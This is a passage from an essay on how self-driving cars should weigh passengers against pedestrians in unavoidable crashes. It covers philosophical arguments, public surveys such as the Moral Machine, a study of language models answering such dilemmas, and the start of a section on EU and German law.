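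Mercedes told Jalopnik that the magazine had left out some of von Hugo's words. But Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* has nearly identical quotations, so one reporter's mistake is unlikely to explain the wording. Neither outlet seems to have published a full transcript. Both include his remark that 99 per cent of the engineering work goes into preventing such situations.

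Nyholm suggests that the people who objected did not see themselves as future Mercedes owners, which may explain the outcry even though surveys suggest that people want their own cars to protect them. Daimler's reply calmed the outcry, but an engineer couldn't use it to decide what the car should do when a pedestrian steps into the road.

### What certainty is worth

Von Hugo had a point about uncertainty. A car that swerves into a wall to miss a pedestrian may still clip her, or leave her standing in front of the next car. These invented chances of survival show how much that matters:

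| | Passenger | Each pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| The car protects its passenger | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| The car hits the wall | 0.19 | 0.70 |

Protecting the passenger raises her chance of survival by 80 percentage points, while hitting the wall raises each pedestrian's by 60. With one pedestrian, the car should protect its passenger even if it counts everyone equally. With two, hitting the wall saves an expected 1.2 pedestrians and loses an expected 0.8 passengers, so the car should protect the pedestrians. If following traffic were so dangerous that hitting the wall raised each pedestrian's chance by only 25 points, it would take four pedestrians to outweigh the passenger.

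Uncertainty therefore justifies giving a rescue less weight, which a planner already does when it multiplies harm by probability, but it doesn't justify putting the passenger first regardless of how many people are in the road. The philosophy paper *Should the probabilities count?* (Berndt, 2011) examines the general problem of rescues that differ in both their chances of success and the number of people involved.

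Von Hugo's rule does worst when the passenger is fairly safe either way. Suppose the car is going more slowly, and the passenger has a 97 per cent chance of surviving if it hits the wall and a 99 per cent chance if it hits a pedestrian instead. The pedestrian has a 60 per cent chance of surviving if hit. The passenger is still the person the car is surest to save, but raising her chance of survival by two percentage points would lower the pedestrian's by about 40.

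### Self-preservation, customers and sales

A better argument for protecting passengers starts from what human drivers are morally permitted to do. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines a careful driver, Sherry, whose car goes out of control in a freak accident and heads for Peter, who is sunbathing in a park. She can save him only by steering into a ravine and risking her own life. Most non-utilitarian philosophers think that people may give their own lives some extra weight. It would be wrong for Sherry to steer towards Peter to save herself, but perhaps morality would demand too much if it required her to steer into the ravine.

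Kauppinen leaves that open, because his main point is that a programmer is not in Sherry's position. The programmer is like a stranger who can steer her car by remote control and knows neither person. Self-preservation gives such a stranger no reason to favour her.

One argument for protecting passengers is that the car acts as their representative. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, think that a passenger probably expects her car to act on her behalf and show some partiality towards her and her family, but they don't think only her interests should count. This seems right, but a representative has no more rights than the person it represents. A bodyguard may pull his client out of the way of a bullet, but he may not use a passer-by to shield her. At most, then, the argument allows a car to stay on course when leaving it would kill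 the passenger. It doesn't allow the car to swerve into somebody who was safe.

The burden on the passenger is also much smaller when engineers write the rule than when the car reaches the edge of the ravine. If dilemma cases occurred once every 100 million miles, someone who rode 10,000 miles a year would face one about every 10,000 years. Kauppinen thinks it is reasonable to ask people to accept a tiny chance of dying to spare a stranger, even if asking them to accept almost certain death would be too much.

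A company owes its customers good seat belts and airbags, which don't endanger pedestrians. It might feel that it owes more to paying customers than to other people, but a duty to a customer doesn't normally include a right to put somebody else at risk. A builder who owes a client a sound roof still may not endanger the neighbours while replacing it. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) accepts that companies can simply give customers what they want for many products, but treats automated cars as an exception. It also doubts that companies would comply with an ethical restriction that lowered their profits, which is a good reason for somebody else to set the rule.

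It is harder to dismiss the argument that putting passengers first would save lives by selling more automated cars. In a country that would have 10,000 road deaths a year if humans drove every car, automated cars that cause 80 per cent fewer deaths would save 80 lives a year for each percentage point of traffic that switched to them. If putting passengers first killed an extra 20 people outside the car each year, another quarter of one per cent of traffic would have to switch to offset those deaths.

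It is uncertain whether giving passengers priority would persuade buyers. Participants in Krügel's representative German survey accepted some risk to themselves for the sake of other road users, and robotaxi passengers don't buy the car. Voters may also refuse to have the cars on their streets if they expect them to sacrifice pedestrians, and the reaction to von Hugo suggests that some would. Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies only a concession to nervous buyers and doesn't show that passengers matter more. The concession should end once people would use the cars without it.

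### Counting everyone equally

The obvious alternative is to give everyone the same weight, whether inside or outside the car, and take the trajectory with the lowest total risk. In the example with the wall, a car following this rule would endanger its passenger to spare two pedestrians, but not to spare one.

Kauppinen accepts a limited version of the rule, in which many small harms can't outweigh a large one. A harm counts only if it is serious enough compared with the competing harms. For example, suppose a driver must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or start a rock slide that will crush a thousand parked cars, and the risk of each is the same. The driver should start the rock slide.

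The more serious objection is that minimising harm may mean sacrificing one person for others. In a case that Kauppinen calls *Reckless*, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck, too close for him to stop. A wall blocks the left side of the street, and Sven is walking back to work on the right. If each person the truck hits has a 50 per cent chance of dying, staying on course means 1.5 expected deaths and swerving right means 0.5. A planner that counts everyone equally would therefore swerve into Sven.

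Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the students chose to run into the road and Sven did nothing to cause the danger. But he accepts that the number of people harmed can matter. If a driver must run over either one innocent person or three, he thinks it is surely right to steer towards the one.

A defender of equal weights can use the Ethics Commission's comparison with vaccination, since applying equal weights in a hundred such emergencies would kill 50 people on the pavement but save 150 in the road. However, some people are more likely than others to be in the road. Someone who walks carefully and keeps to the pavement would bear extra risk for the sake of people who don't, and she would have no way to avoid it.

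### People outside first

Four differences between passengers and pedestrians might justify protecting the people outside the car first. The passenger chose the ride, benefits from it, brought a car weighing a tonne and a half into the street, and has that car to protect her.

Kauppinen's argument rests mainly on the choice. He holds that a person is liable to bear the risk of an accident if she is at least slightly responsible for the situation that led to it, which requires three things:

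- She could have known that what she did carried a real risk of forcing somebody to bear a danger.
- She could have done something else at a reasonable cost.
- She acted voluntarily.

"Liable" here means only that the harm would not violate her rights, not that she deserves it or that anyone should blame her. The idea comes from Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence and rests on the thought that if harm has to fall on somebody, it is fairer for it to fall on the person whose choice created it.

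He applies this to Jerry, who keeps his automated car well maintained. A freak event sends the car off the road, and it must either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or carry Jerry into a ravine. Jerry knew that riding in a fast, heavy machine carries some risk to others, and he could have skipped the trip. Janey had no reason to think that lying on the grass would endanger anyone. A programmer with no special duty to either should therefore direct the danger towards Jerry.

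The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin would object that Jerry did only what other owners do and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability, since Jerry's choice is still the reason somebody has to suffer. But because Jerry took care, his liability is low. Kauppinen suggests that the car should perhaps pick at random, with a four in five chance of endangering Jerry and a one in five chance of endangering Janey. In a hundred such accidents, the car would endanger the passenger about 80 times and the bystander about 20 times. If the car instead gave bystanders' injuries a fixed extra weight, even a weight of 1.01 would make it endanger the passenger all hundred times when the injuries at stake were equal.

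Passengers benefit from the ride, which adds a little to this argument, although pedestrians can benefit from automated vehicles too, for example when a van is bringing them a parcel. The car's protective shell adds less than it seems to, because a planner that estimates injuries has already accounted for the belt and the airbag. Giving pedestrians extra weight because they lack that protection would count it twice.

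The protection a car's shell gives its passengers also has limits. Evans and colleagues use thresholds for severe injury, drawn from crash research and measured as the change in a person's velocity. The threshold is 25 km/h for a pedestrian, 28 km/h for someone in a car that hits something head-on, and only 20 km/h for someone sitting on the side of the car that is hit. Passengers stay far below these thresholds when their car hits a pedestrian, but exceed them when it hits a wall at 36 km/h. The thresholds come from different studies with slightly different definitions of severe injury, but they are a reason not to assume that passengers can always withstand a crash.

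In the "ethical valence theory" of Evans and colleagues, every road user has a claim on the car, which is stronger the worse a collision would hurt them. Each also has a "valence", a rank that reflects what the public finds acceptable, such as extra concern for vulnerable road users. A "moral profile" combines the two. A "risk-averse altruist" car protects the person with the highest valence as long as the risk to its passenger isn't severe. A "threshold egoist" car protects its passenger as long as the risk to someone with a higher valence isn't severe. Evans and colleagues don't themselves rank people outside the car first.

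The names are misleading in the worst cases. If a pedestrian has the higher valence and the car drops its usual priority whenever the condition fails, the two profiles work out like this:

| Who could suffer severe harm | "Altruist" protects | "Egoist" protects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Pedestrian | Passenger |
| Only the pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Only the passenger | Passenger | Passenger |
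| Both | Passenger | Pedestrian |

When both lives are in danger, the altruist profile saves the passenger and the egoist profile saves the pedestrian, so a buyer who chose the egoist for her own safety would be choosing the wrong profile. Both profiles make the same choice in each of the two middle rows, where only one person could be severely hurt, and most people would probably agree with those choices.

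### A child in the back seat

An argument based on choice doesn't apply to a six-year-old whose father straps her into the car. She doesn't know that the ride endangers anyone, couldn't have refused it and didn't choose it, so she meets none of Kauppinen's conditions. On his account she is as innocent as Janey. Her father is slightly liable, but the car can't drive him into the ravine without taking her too.

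Some adults are in a similar position. A blind person with no bus service may have no reasonable way to get to work except in an automated car. Kauppinen himself mentions a driver who is the only person who can get a heart attack patient to hospital in time, and he thinks this driver probably isn't liable at all. A robotaxi company could ask customers why they were travelling and whether they could have walked, but nobody would want the answers to affect who dies.

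Because of these exceptions, the car shouldn't always put the people outside it first. An adult passenger is usually a little more responsible for the danger than a bystander, and that can decide a case where their likely injuries are similar. It can't justify killing a child in the car to spare a bystander a broken leg. It also gives no reason to favor people in other cars over the car's own passengers, since both groups chose to travel in something heavy.

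### A pedestrian on a red light

If choice makes the passenger liable, it should also make a pedestrian who ignores a red light liable. She could have waited perhaps a minute, and by Kauppinen's reasoning she is more responsible than a passenger who only took a ride. So the danger should fall on her, even though she is outside the car and unprotected.

But the same movement can have quite different explanations. In Kauppinen's *Lost Runners*, Abe, Ben and Constantine are running the Stockholm marathon when a misleading sign sends them off the route. They believe, with good reason, that the road is closed to traffic, so they jump over a barrier into the path of a car. They look much like Tom, Dick and Harry to a camera, but they couldn't have known about the danger and aren't liable. Kauppinen thinks the driver should hit one man on the pavement if that is the only way to avoid them.

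The Munich planner's discount for people who break traffic rules has the same weakness. If one in five people who cross on red are small children, confused or running away from someone, the discount is unjust to that fifth. A smaller discount would be less unjust to them but would also protect everybody else less.

Kauppinen admits that cars won't be able to make such judgements in the near future. He sees this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to limit automated driving in crowded places, and perhaps to have humans take over there, even if this causes more accidents overall. The extra accidents don't seem justified. Ricky works out from the students' appearance and the time of year that they are drunk, but few drivers could do that in the second before a collision, and most would do better to brake.

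Part of the argument can be applied without knowing what anyone is thinking. A car can usually detect that Sven is on the pavement and the students are in the road, so a rule against steering into people who are out of the way would protect him. The rule would also protect the man on the pavement in the marathon case. Kauppinen would consider that a mistake, but people on pavements could at least predict what the car would do.

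### The worst-off first

Another proposal is to favor whoever would be worst off, regardless of fault or total harm. The political philosopher John Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what rules people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own position in society. He thought they would choose rules that made the worst-off as well off as possible, a principle called maximin. Derek Leben applied it to cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), using each person's chance of survival to measure how well off they are. In *Ethics for Robots*, he defends the approach more generally, treating moral theories as attempts to explain how self-interested creatures can cooperate.

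Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) illustrates the method with a passenger and four pedestrians. For each action, the car finds the lowest chance of survival anyone would have, then takes the action for which that chance is highest.

| | Passenger | Each of four pedestrians | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
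| Swerve into the wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

The car brakes because the pedestrians' 5 per cent chance of surviving is better than the passenger's 1 per cent chance against the wall. It hits the four pedestrians and probably kills nearly all of them, causing almost three more expected deaths than hitting the wall would. If the two chances were swapped, the car would swerve. No injury model can reliably distinguish a 1 per cent chance of survival from a 5 per cent chance, so the car's choice would often depend on an error in the estimate.

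If both low figures are 0.05, the actions tie. Leben's procedure then sets aside the tied figures and compares the rest, which are all 0.99, so the car chooses at random. Keeling, who rejects Leben's proposal, notes that the usual form of the rule, leximin, favours the greater number under full information. Leximin compares the worst-off person under each action, then the second worst-off, and so on. The second worst-off person has a 0.05 chance of surviving if the car brakes and 0.99 if it swerves, so a car following leximin would save the four.

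Leben answers the complaint that his rule is counterintuitive by saying that every moral rule is counterintuitive when followed consistently. He also considers whether people might take fewer precautions because his rule favors whoever is most likely to die. As with the motorcyclists' helmets, such dilemmas are too rare to make that worthwhile.

Keeling questions the use of maximin behind the veil of ignorance. He relies on a standard assumption about rational choice, that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome shouldn't outweigh a large gain. People act on this assumption whenever they cross a road to get something they want. Maximin conflicts with it because it ranks options only by their worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Keeling also doubts that Rawls's theory covers this kind of case. Rawls defined primary goods as things everybody wants whatever else they want. Survival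 is one, but it isn't obvious that a chance of survival is too.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best outcome for the worst-off person, can greatly increase the risk to others for a small gain to one person. In one example, a passenger has a 50 per cent chance of survival on the first path and four pedestrians have 51 per cent each. On the second path, the passenger has 49 per cent and the pedestrians have 99 per cent each. A car following maximin would take the first path, which raises the passenger's chance by one percentage point and lowers each pedestrian's by 48. The expected number of deaths would be 2.46 instead of 0.55.

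A self-interested person who might turn out to be any of the five would surely choose the second path, because her average chance of survival would be 89 per cent instead of about 51. Rawls could reply that people behind his veil are so cautious because it hides the odds as well as their positions. But Leben's algorithm can't run without at least an estimate of the odds. The attractive idea in Leben's proposal is that nobody should bear an enormous risk for small gains to others. A planner can respect that idea by giving extra weight to large individual risks, without ignoring everyone except the worst-off.

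### A knob for the owner

People disagree about whom the car should protect, so perhaps they should choose for themselves. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor propose an "ethical knob" that would protect others at one end, protect the passengers at the other and treat everyone equally in the middle.

The knob could work by changing a weight. Let the passenger's harm count $w$ and a pedestrian's $1-w$, so that 0.5 treats them equally. If swerving means an expected harm of 0.3 to the passenger and braking means 0.6 to the pedestrian, the car swerves as long as

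$$0.3\,w < 0.6\,(1-w)$$

which is true for any setting below two-thirds. A mildly selfish owner would still spare the pedestrian, and only a fairly selfish one would not.

Nyholm notes that an advantage of letting people choose the setting is that they may be easier to hold responsible for a crash. He also suggests a compromise in which the law sets limits and people may choose more altruistic settings within them. Kauppinen takes nearly the same view, arguing that owners may volunteer to sacrifice themselves, and may perhaps choose freely where only minor injuries are at stake, but may not sacrifice someone else to save themselves.

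Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object to the knob on grounds of self-interest alone, arguing that it would create a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version of that game, which Philosophical Disquisitions describes, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. They therefore betray each other and serve five years each, when they would have served two if both had stayed silent.

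Invented figures show how cars could produce the same trap. Suppose that dilemma cases expose each person to two yearly risks of death, one in her own car and one from other people's cars. The first is 3 in a million if her car minimises total harm and 1 in a million if it protects her. The second is 2 in a million if other people's cars minimise total harm and 6 in a million if they protect their own passengers. Her total risk, in deaths per million, is then:

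| | Others minimise total harm | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises total harm | 5 | 9 |
| Her car protects her | 3 | 7 |

Whatever other owners do, an owner lowers her own risk by 2 in a million if her car protects her. Every owner has the same reason to choose that setting, so everyone faces a risk of 7 in a million, when it would be 5 in a million if nobody chose it. An owner who gave up this protection alone would raise her own risk from 7 to 9 in a million. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a setting which is mandatory for everyone is in everyone's interest.

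The conclusion depends on the figures being similar for everyone. A man who goes everywhere in his own car, and faces only a quarter of the usual danger from other people's cars, has a total risk of 3.5 in a million if all cars minimise harm and 2.5 in a million if all cars protect their passengers. He is better off with the selfish setting. A woman who owns no car faces a risk of 2 in a million in the first case and 6 in a million in the second, and she has no setting to choose. A mandatory setting may well be fairer to her, but that is a moral reason for it, and an appeal to self-interest won't persuade him.

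*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, personal or mandatory. But removing the settings only moves the choice of whom to protect from the owner to whoever wrote the ordinary driving software.

### Fault, numbers and consent

The disagreement is partly about who created the risk. Von Hugo's rule, equal weighting and maximin ignore how the emergency came about, while Kauppinen takes it into account. His sunbather example makes responsibility for the risk look easier to assign than it is. Someone who lawfully crosses a busy road also knows that her presence might one day force a driver to choose, and she may have no more need to go out than the passenger has. The main difference is that a 75 kg person on foot rarely endangers anybody else. People who find that difference important will give the pedestrian some priority, unlike those who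 think that both are simply using the road.

The second disagreement is about whether the number of people saved matters. The philosopher John Taurek imagined a drug that can save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five people who need a fifth each. He denied that anyone has to save the five. A coin toss would give all six the same chance of survival, but would save three people on average instead of five. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks that numbers matter, but denies that people must choose between counting and caring about equal chances. *Save the Five* tries to persuade people who don't care about numbers, using a premise they should accept: if you can improve somebody's chance of survival without affecting anyone else, you should.

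Evans and colleagues designed their car not to add up people's claims, so the claims of five pedestrians carry no more weight together than one equal claim. A utilitarian planner would always steer away from the five. Taurek's coin toss is harder to accept for a fleet than for one person deciding who gets a bottle of medicine, because the company knows in advance that thousands of tosses will lead to more deaths than a rule that counts people.

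The remaining dispute is about consent. Von Hugo's critics can point out that a passenger could read the company's rule and decide not to get in, while a pedestrian has no such choice. This favours the people outside, as long as the passenger has another way to travel and the company has published its rule. Leben, and Gogoll and Müller, rely instead on what people would agree to if they bargained fairly or looked after their own interests. They reach different rules this way, so imagined consent can't settle the matter alone, and a pedestrian might reasonably want to be asked for her actual consent.

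## What do people want these cars to do?

Surveys can show what people are likely to accept, though they can't give a pedestrian's consent. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) report the best-known surveys on the subject. They ran all six online between June and November 2015. The participants were Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned 25 cents each.

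### One passenger or ten pedestrians

All six surveys included a car that could save pedestrians by sacrificing whoever was inside it.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Sacrificing one passenger or killing ten pedestrians | 76% thought the sacrifice more moral |
| 2 | 451 | Sacrificing the passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
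| 3 | 259 | Buying a car, imagining a family member on board | Median likelihood 19 out of 100 if it minimises deaths, 50 if it protects its passengers |
| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points between types of car | The self-sacrificing car got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | A law that requires the sacrifice | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
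| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with and without such a law | Median likelihood 21 with the law, 59 without |

In the first study, participants also rated the most moral way to program a car, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85. When they guessed how the cars would actually behave, the median was 70, so they expected cars to favour their passengers somewhat more than they thought was moral.

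The second study comes closest to testing whether people value a passenger's life more than a pedestrian's, because one version involves one of each. Only 23 per cent of participants wanted the car to sacrifice its passenger for the pedestrian. This result may overstate the preference for passengers, because the car would have had to swerve to save the pedestrian, and some participants may have seen no reason to swerve if somebody would die either way.

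In the third study, participants rated the morality of the sacrifice at about 60 out of 100 even when they imagined a family member beside them, but they were much less likely to buy a car that would make it. They weren't keen to buy the protective car either, giving it a median rating of only 50.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because participants wanted the benefit of other people's self-sacrificing cars without riding in one themselves. Gogoll and Müller describe the same problem. The usual solution is a rule for everybody, but participants disliked that too, and many said it would put them off buying the car. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore worry that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying the switch to safer cars.

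The surveys are better evidence of the conflict than of its effect on sales. In 2015 nobody could buy such a car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinions may change. The questions also described crashes in which the passenger was certain to die. A real buyer would face only a tiny chance of that, and would probably think more about the price. Krügel's German participants accepted some risk, which is much easier than accepting certain death.

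Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, cite three later surveys, published between 2022 and 2024, in which people's moral preferences also differed from their purchase decisions. For one of them, Sui questioned 460 people in 2023. By Milford and colleagues' account, respondents wanted to save the greater number when only pedestrians were in danger, but were reluctant to sacrifice themselves to save five others. They preferred a hybrid design that limits self-sacrifice and minimises pedestrian deaths, and said they would buy such a car. So the conflict seems real, but people may accept a compromise that the 2016 surveys didn't offer.

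### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) put similar questions to far more people through a game-like website launched in June 2016. In each case, a car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Players click on the outcome they prefer, and each session has 13 cases. Players from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

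The cases vary nine factors: whether the characters are humans or pets, how many there are, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car must swerve to spare them. A computer combines these factors largely at random, and about 26 million combinations are possible. The randomness lets researchers measure the influence of one factor, because differences in the others cancel out on average.

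They call this measure the average marginal component effect. For passengers and pedestrians, it is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{pedestrians}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{passengers})$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that players see 1,000 cases in which either the passengers or the pedestrians must die, and spare the pedestrians in 560. The effect is then 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12. For this comparison, Awad and colleagues used only cases without traffic lights. Only pedestrians can cross on red, so if cases with lights were included, the result would partly reflect players' feelings about jaywalking.

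The effect of age was 0.49, meaning players spared the younger group in about three out of four cases. The effect of staying on course was only 0.06, meaning players kept the car on course in about 53 cases out of 100. Players also preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, but Awad and colleagues describe this preference as weak. It was about equally weak in all three of their country groups, while the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the mostly Asian and Islamic group than in the other two.

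Very different patterns of choice can produce the same average. In the invented example, every player might lean slightly towards the pedestrians, or 12 per cent of players might always spare them while everyone else splits evenly.

Even a weak preference for pedestrians is hard to reconcile with the 23 per cent in the 2016 survey. The results may differ because the Moral Machine varies which group dies if the car does nothing. In some cases the car is heading for a barrier and must swerve into the pedestrians to save its passengers. A player who dislikes swerving then favours the pedestrians, whereas in the 2016 survey the same dislike favoured the passenger.

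### What the game leaves out

Players know for certain who each character is and who will die, which no real car does. Awad and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. The certainty probably affects the answers about passengers most. In the game, a crash into the barrier kills everyone in the car, but on a city street the passengers would usually survive. A player who saves the passengers from certain death might choose differently if they risked only a broken rib. Because the brakes have failed, players also can't choose to brake hard in the lane, which Google's engineer thought was almost always the right choice.

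The players also selected themselves. With millions of decisions, the statistical margin of error is tiny, but it doesn't include any bias from who chose to play. Awad and colleagues point out that culturally similar countries gave similar answers, which random clicking wouldn't produce. They also found that age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to the answers of the 492,921 players who filled in a questionnaire. This suggests that a sample with the right mix of ages and incomes would give much the same results. But we still don't know how people who found the game distasteful and closed the page would have answered.

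Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object to the forced choice. A player who thinks a car should ignore sex must still choose whether it kills the man or the woman. Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain a simplified set of questions. About half could choose only which group the car should save, while the rest could also say that it should treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it.

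Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the game had made players choose between black and white people. Their average choices might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

In a reply published alongside the criticism, the Moral Machine researchers point to the wording of the options. The first two said whom the car would kill, while the third said only that it would treat lives equally. They argue that fewer people would pick the third if it were described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With this wording, 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to treat men and women equally. But support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points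 on half of the questions, and 53.1 per cent now wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

The reply also includes previously unpublished data. After a session, players could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with equal treatment in the middle. Each slider started at the website's estimate of the player's preference, so someone with a strong estimated preference had to move it to choose equal treatment. Among 585,531 players who used the sliders, the most common position was the middle for sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, but off-centre for age, numbers, legal crossing, and humans against pets.

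Social status gave the most awkward result. Players tended to save executives over homeless people in the game but asked for equal treatment on the sliders. The researchers accept that the game may have recorded a bias that players wouldn't want a car to act on.

The two teams' results still differ on age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while the slider users favoured the young. But equal treatment of passengers and pedestrians was the most common answer with both methods.

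That answer is too vague for an engineer to implement. A car can treat men and women equally by not detecting anyone's sex, but it can't ignore who is a passenger and who is a pedestrian, because hitting a barrier hurts the passenger and staying on course hurts the pedestrian. "Equally" could mean that each injury has the same weight, that each person bears the same risk, or that the car picks at random. Giving each injury the same weight often puts the passenger in danger, which might surprise some of the people who chose equality, and neither survey asked them about it.

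### Steering, interviews and workshops

In virtual-reality driving studies, people steer a simulated car instead of clicking on a picture, which can add the time pressure that an online game lacks. But an engineer deciding how to program a car may learn less from these reactions than from calm answers. A driver's reaction in two seconds may be the unplanned reflex that Lin describes, and she might regret it a minute later. These studies measure how people drive in an emergency, which may differ from how they want a car to drive for them.

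Interviews let researchers ask for reasons. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 specialists, most of them in Western countries. Of the 46, 33 had worked directly on developing automated vehicles. In one of the two cases they discussed, a boulder falls in front of a car, which can either hit the boulder and kill its occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, for example by adding passengers or making somebody younger, to see what would change the specialist's mind.

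Seventeen specialists cited the number of lives at stake, some for practical reasons, such as that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's. Ten put traffic rules first. Eight refused to shift the danger from the occupant to the pedestrian, however the interviewers changed the scenario, because the occupant had chosen to travel by car. This is close to Kauppinen's argument, although one specialist extended it to children because their parents had accepted the risk for them. Three insisted on protecting the occupant in every version, and one of them reported hearing from several companies that the people in the car come first.

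That remark is hearsay. The counts can't show what the industry thinks, because the researchers found participants partly through other participants and varied the follow-up questions between interviews. Six specialists also avoided the question, some by saying the car would have other options. But the interviews show that people who build these cars disagree, so leaving the matter to experts wouldn't settle it.

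The British government used a slower method. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, reports research that will inform the statement of safety principles the government must write for automated vehicles. The researchers held six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. The 84 participants heard from experts, discussed driving scenarios and debated whether "careful and competent" human driving was a good standard for automated cars.

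In the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 37.9 per cent of participants called the standard reasonable before the workshops and 72.6 per cent afterwards. Part of the rise is probably due to what the organisers told them. Many accepted the standard only once they understood that it meant driving better than the average person. The researchers also caution that the 84 participants aren't a representative sample of the country.

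Participants mainly discussed everyday driving, and they described good driving more in terms of behaviour than accident statistics. They wanted cars to anticipate hazards and show consideration for others. Non-drivers in Stirling raised the problem of cars driving too close to cyclists, the kind of small, repeated risk that the Moral Machine can't represent. Drivers in Leicester expected a car to "manage moral decisions", but that phrase is too vague to help an engineer much.

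Participants had clearer views on who should set the standard. They wanted the government to do it and were reluctant to let companies assess their own cars. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety records, the next most popular answer. These views may be a bigger obstacle than any answer to a dilemma for a company that wants to decide for itself how to balance the safety of passengers and pedestrians.

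### When language models play the game

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of large language models on up to 10,000 Moral Machine cases each. He calculated the same nine effects for every model and measured their overall distance from the human ones. The distance fell by about 21 per cent with each tenfold increase in a model's size. On that trend, a model has to be a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer to the human pattern.

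A smaller distance doesn't show that a model's moral judgement is better. The human averages include the preference for executives over homeless people, so a model that matched the averages perfectly would have a bias that the players rejected on the sliders. Takemoto says that nobody has tested whether a smaller distance means better judgement in real situations.

The study shows even less about driving. The models answered written questions in which every outcome was certain, so they didn't have to recognise a pedestrian, estimate an injury or control a car. A model could give the most popular answer in all 10,000 cases and still pass cyclists too closely on the road.

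### Should the majority decide?

Even if researchers could remove all these flaws and find out exactly what most people want, designers would still have to decide how far to follow those preferences. Awad and colleagues don't think that public preferences should necessarily be the main authority on ethical policy. They argue that policymakers still need to know what the public prefers, because people who find the rules repugnant won't buy the cars or tolerate them on the road.

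A majority can hold conflicting views. The participants in 2016 thought that a car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, but said they would rather buy one that wouldn't, and mostly opposed a law to require it. A designer could cite any of these views as what people want. The moral judgement seems the best guide for a rule that applies to everyone's car, since the purchase answers show what people would like for themselves at the expense of others. But because the participants mostly opposed the law, a government couldn't claim their support for imposing the rule.

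A majority can also be unfair to the people it outvotes. About three-quarters of households in England have a car. If most voters chose to protect passengers first, the extra danger would fall mainly on those who walk or cycle the most, many of whom have no car. A vote also wouldn't make it fair to give a homeless person less protection than an executive. Bigman and Gray asked about race, and there too a car shouldn't discriminate even if most people wanted it to.

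The public has a much stronger claim to decide when everyone shares the drawbacks and the benefits, such as when setting how slowly a car should pass a row of parked vans. Slower driving would make residents' streets safer but their trips longer, and engineers have no special knowledge of how much delay people should accept to keep a child safer. The workshops suggest that people can discuss such questions sensibly if they have the time and the facts.

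The surveys leave designers a good deal of freedom in how to weigh passengers against pedestrians, because people mostly ask for equal treatment without saying what it means. But the surveys offer little support for a car that protects its passengers regardless of the harm to others. Most people in the 2016 surveys thought it was wrong for such a car to kill ten pedestrians to save one passenger, though a company that sells one can say that its customers prefer it.

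## What does the law require?

A car that puts its passengers first may suit its buyers, but EU rules have not allowed a driverless car to do so since 2022. They also forbid a driverless car to weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex, in words that closely follow a German law of 2021. That law grew out of 20 rules that the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published in 2017 as advice to the German government. Three of the 20 deal with accidents that nobody can avoid:

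- Rule 7 puts human life first. The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 holds that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
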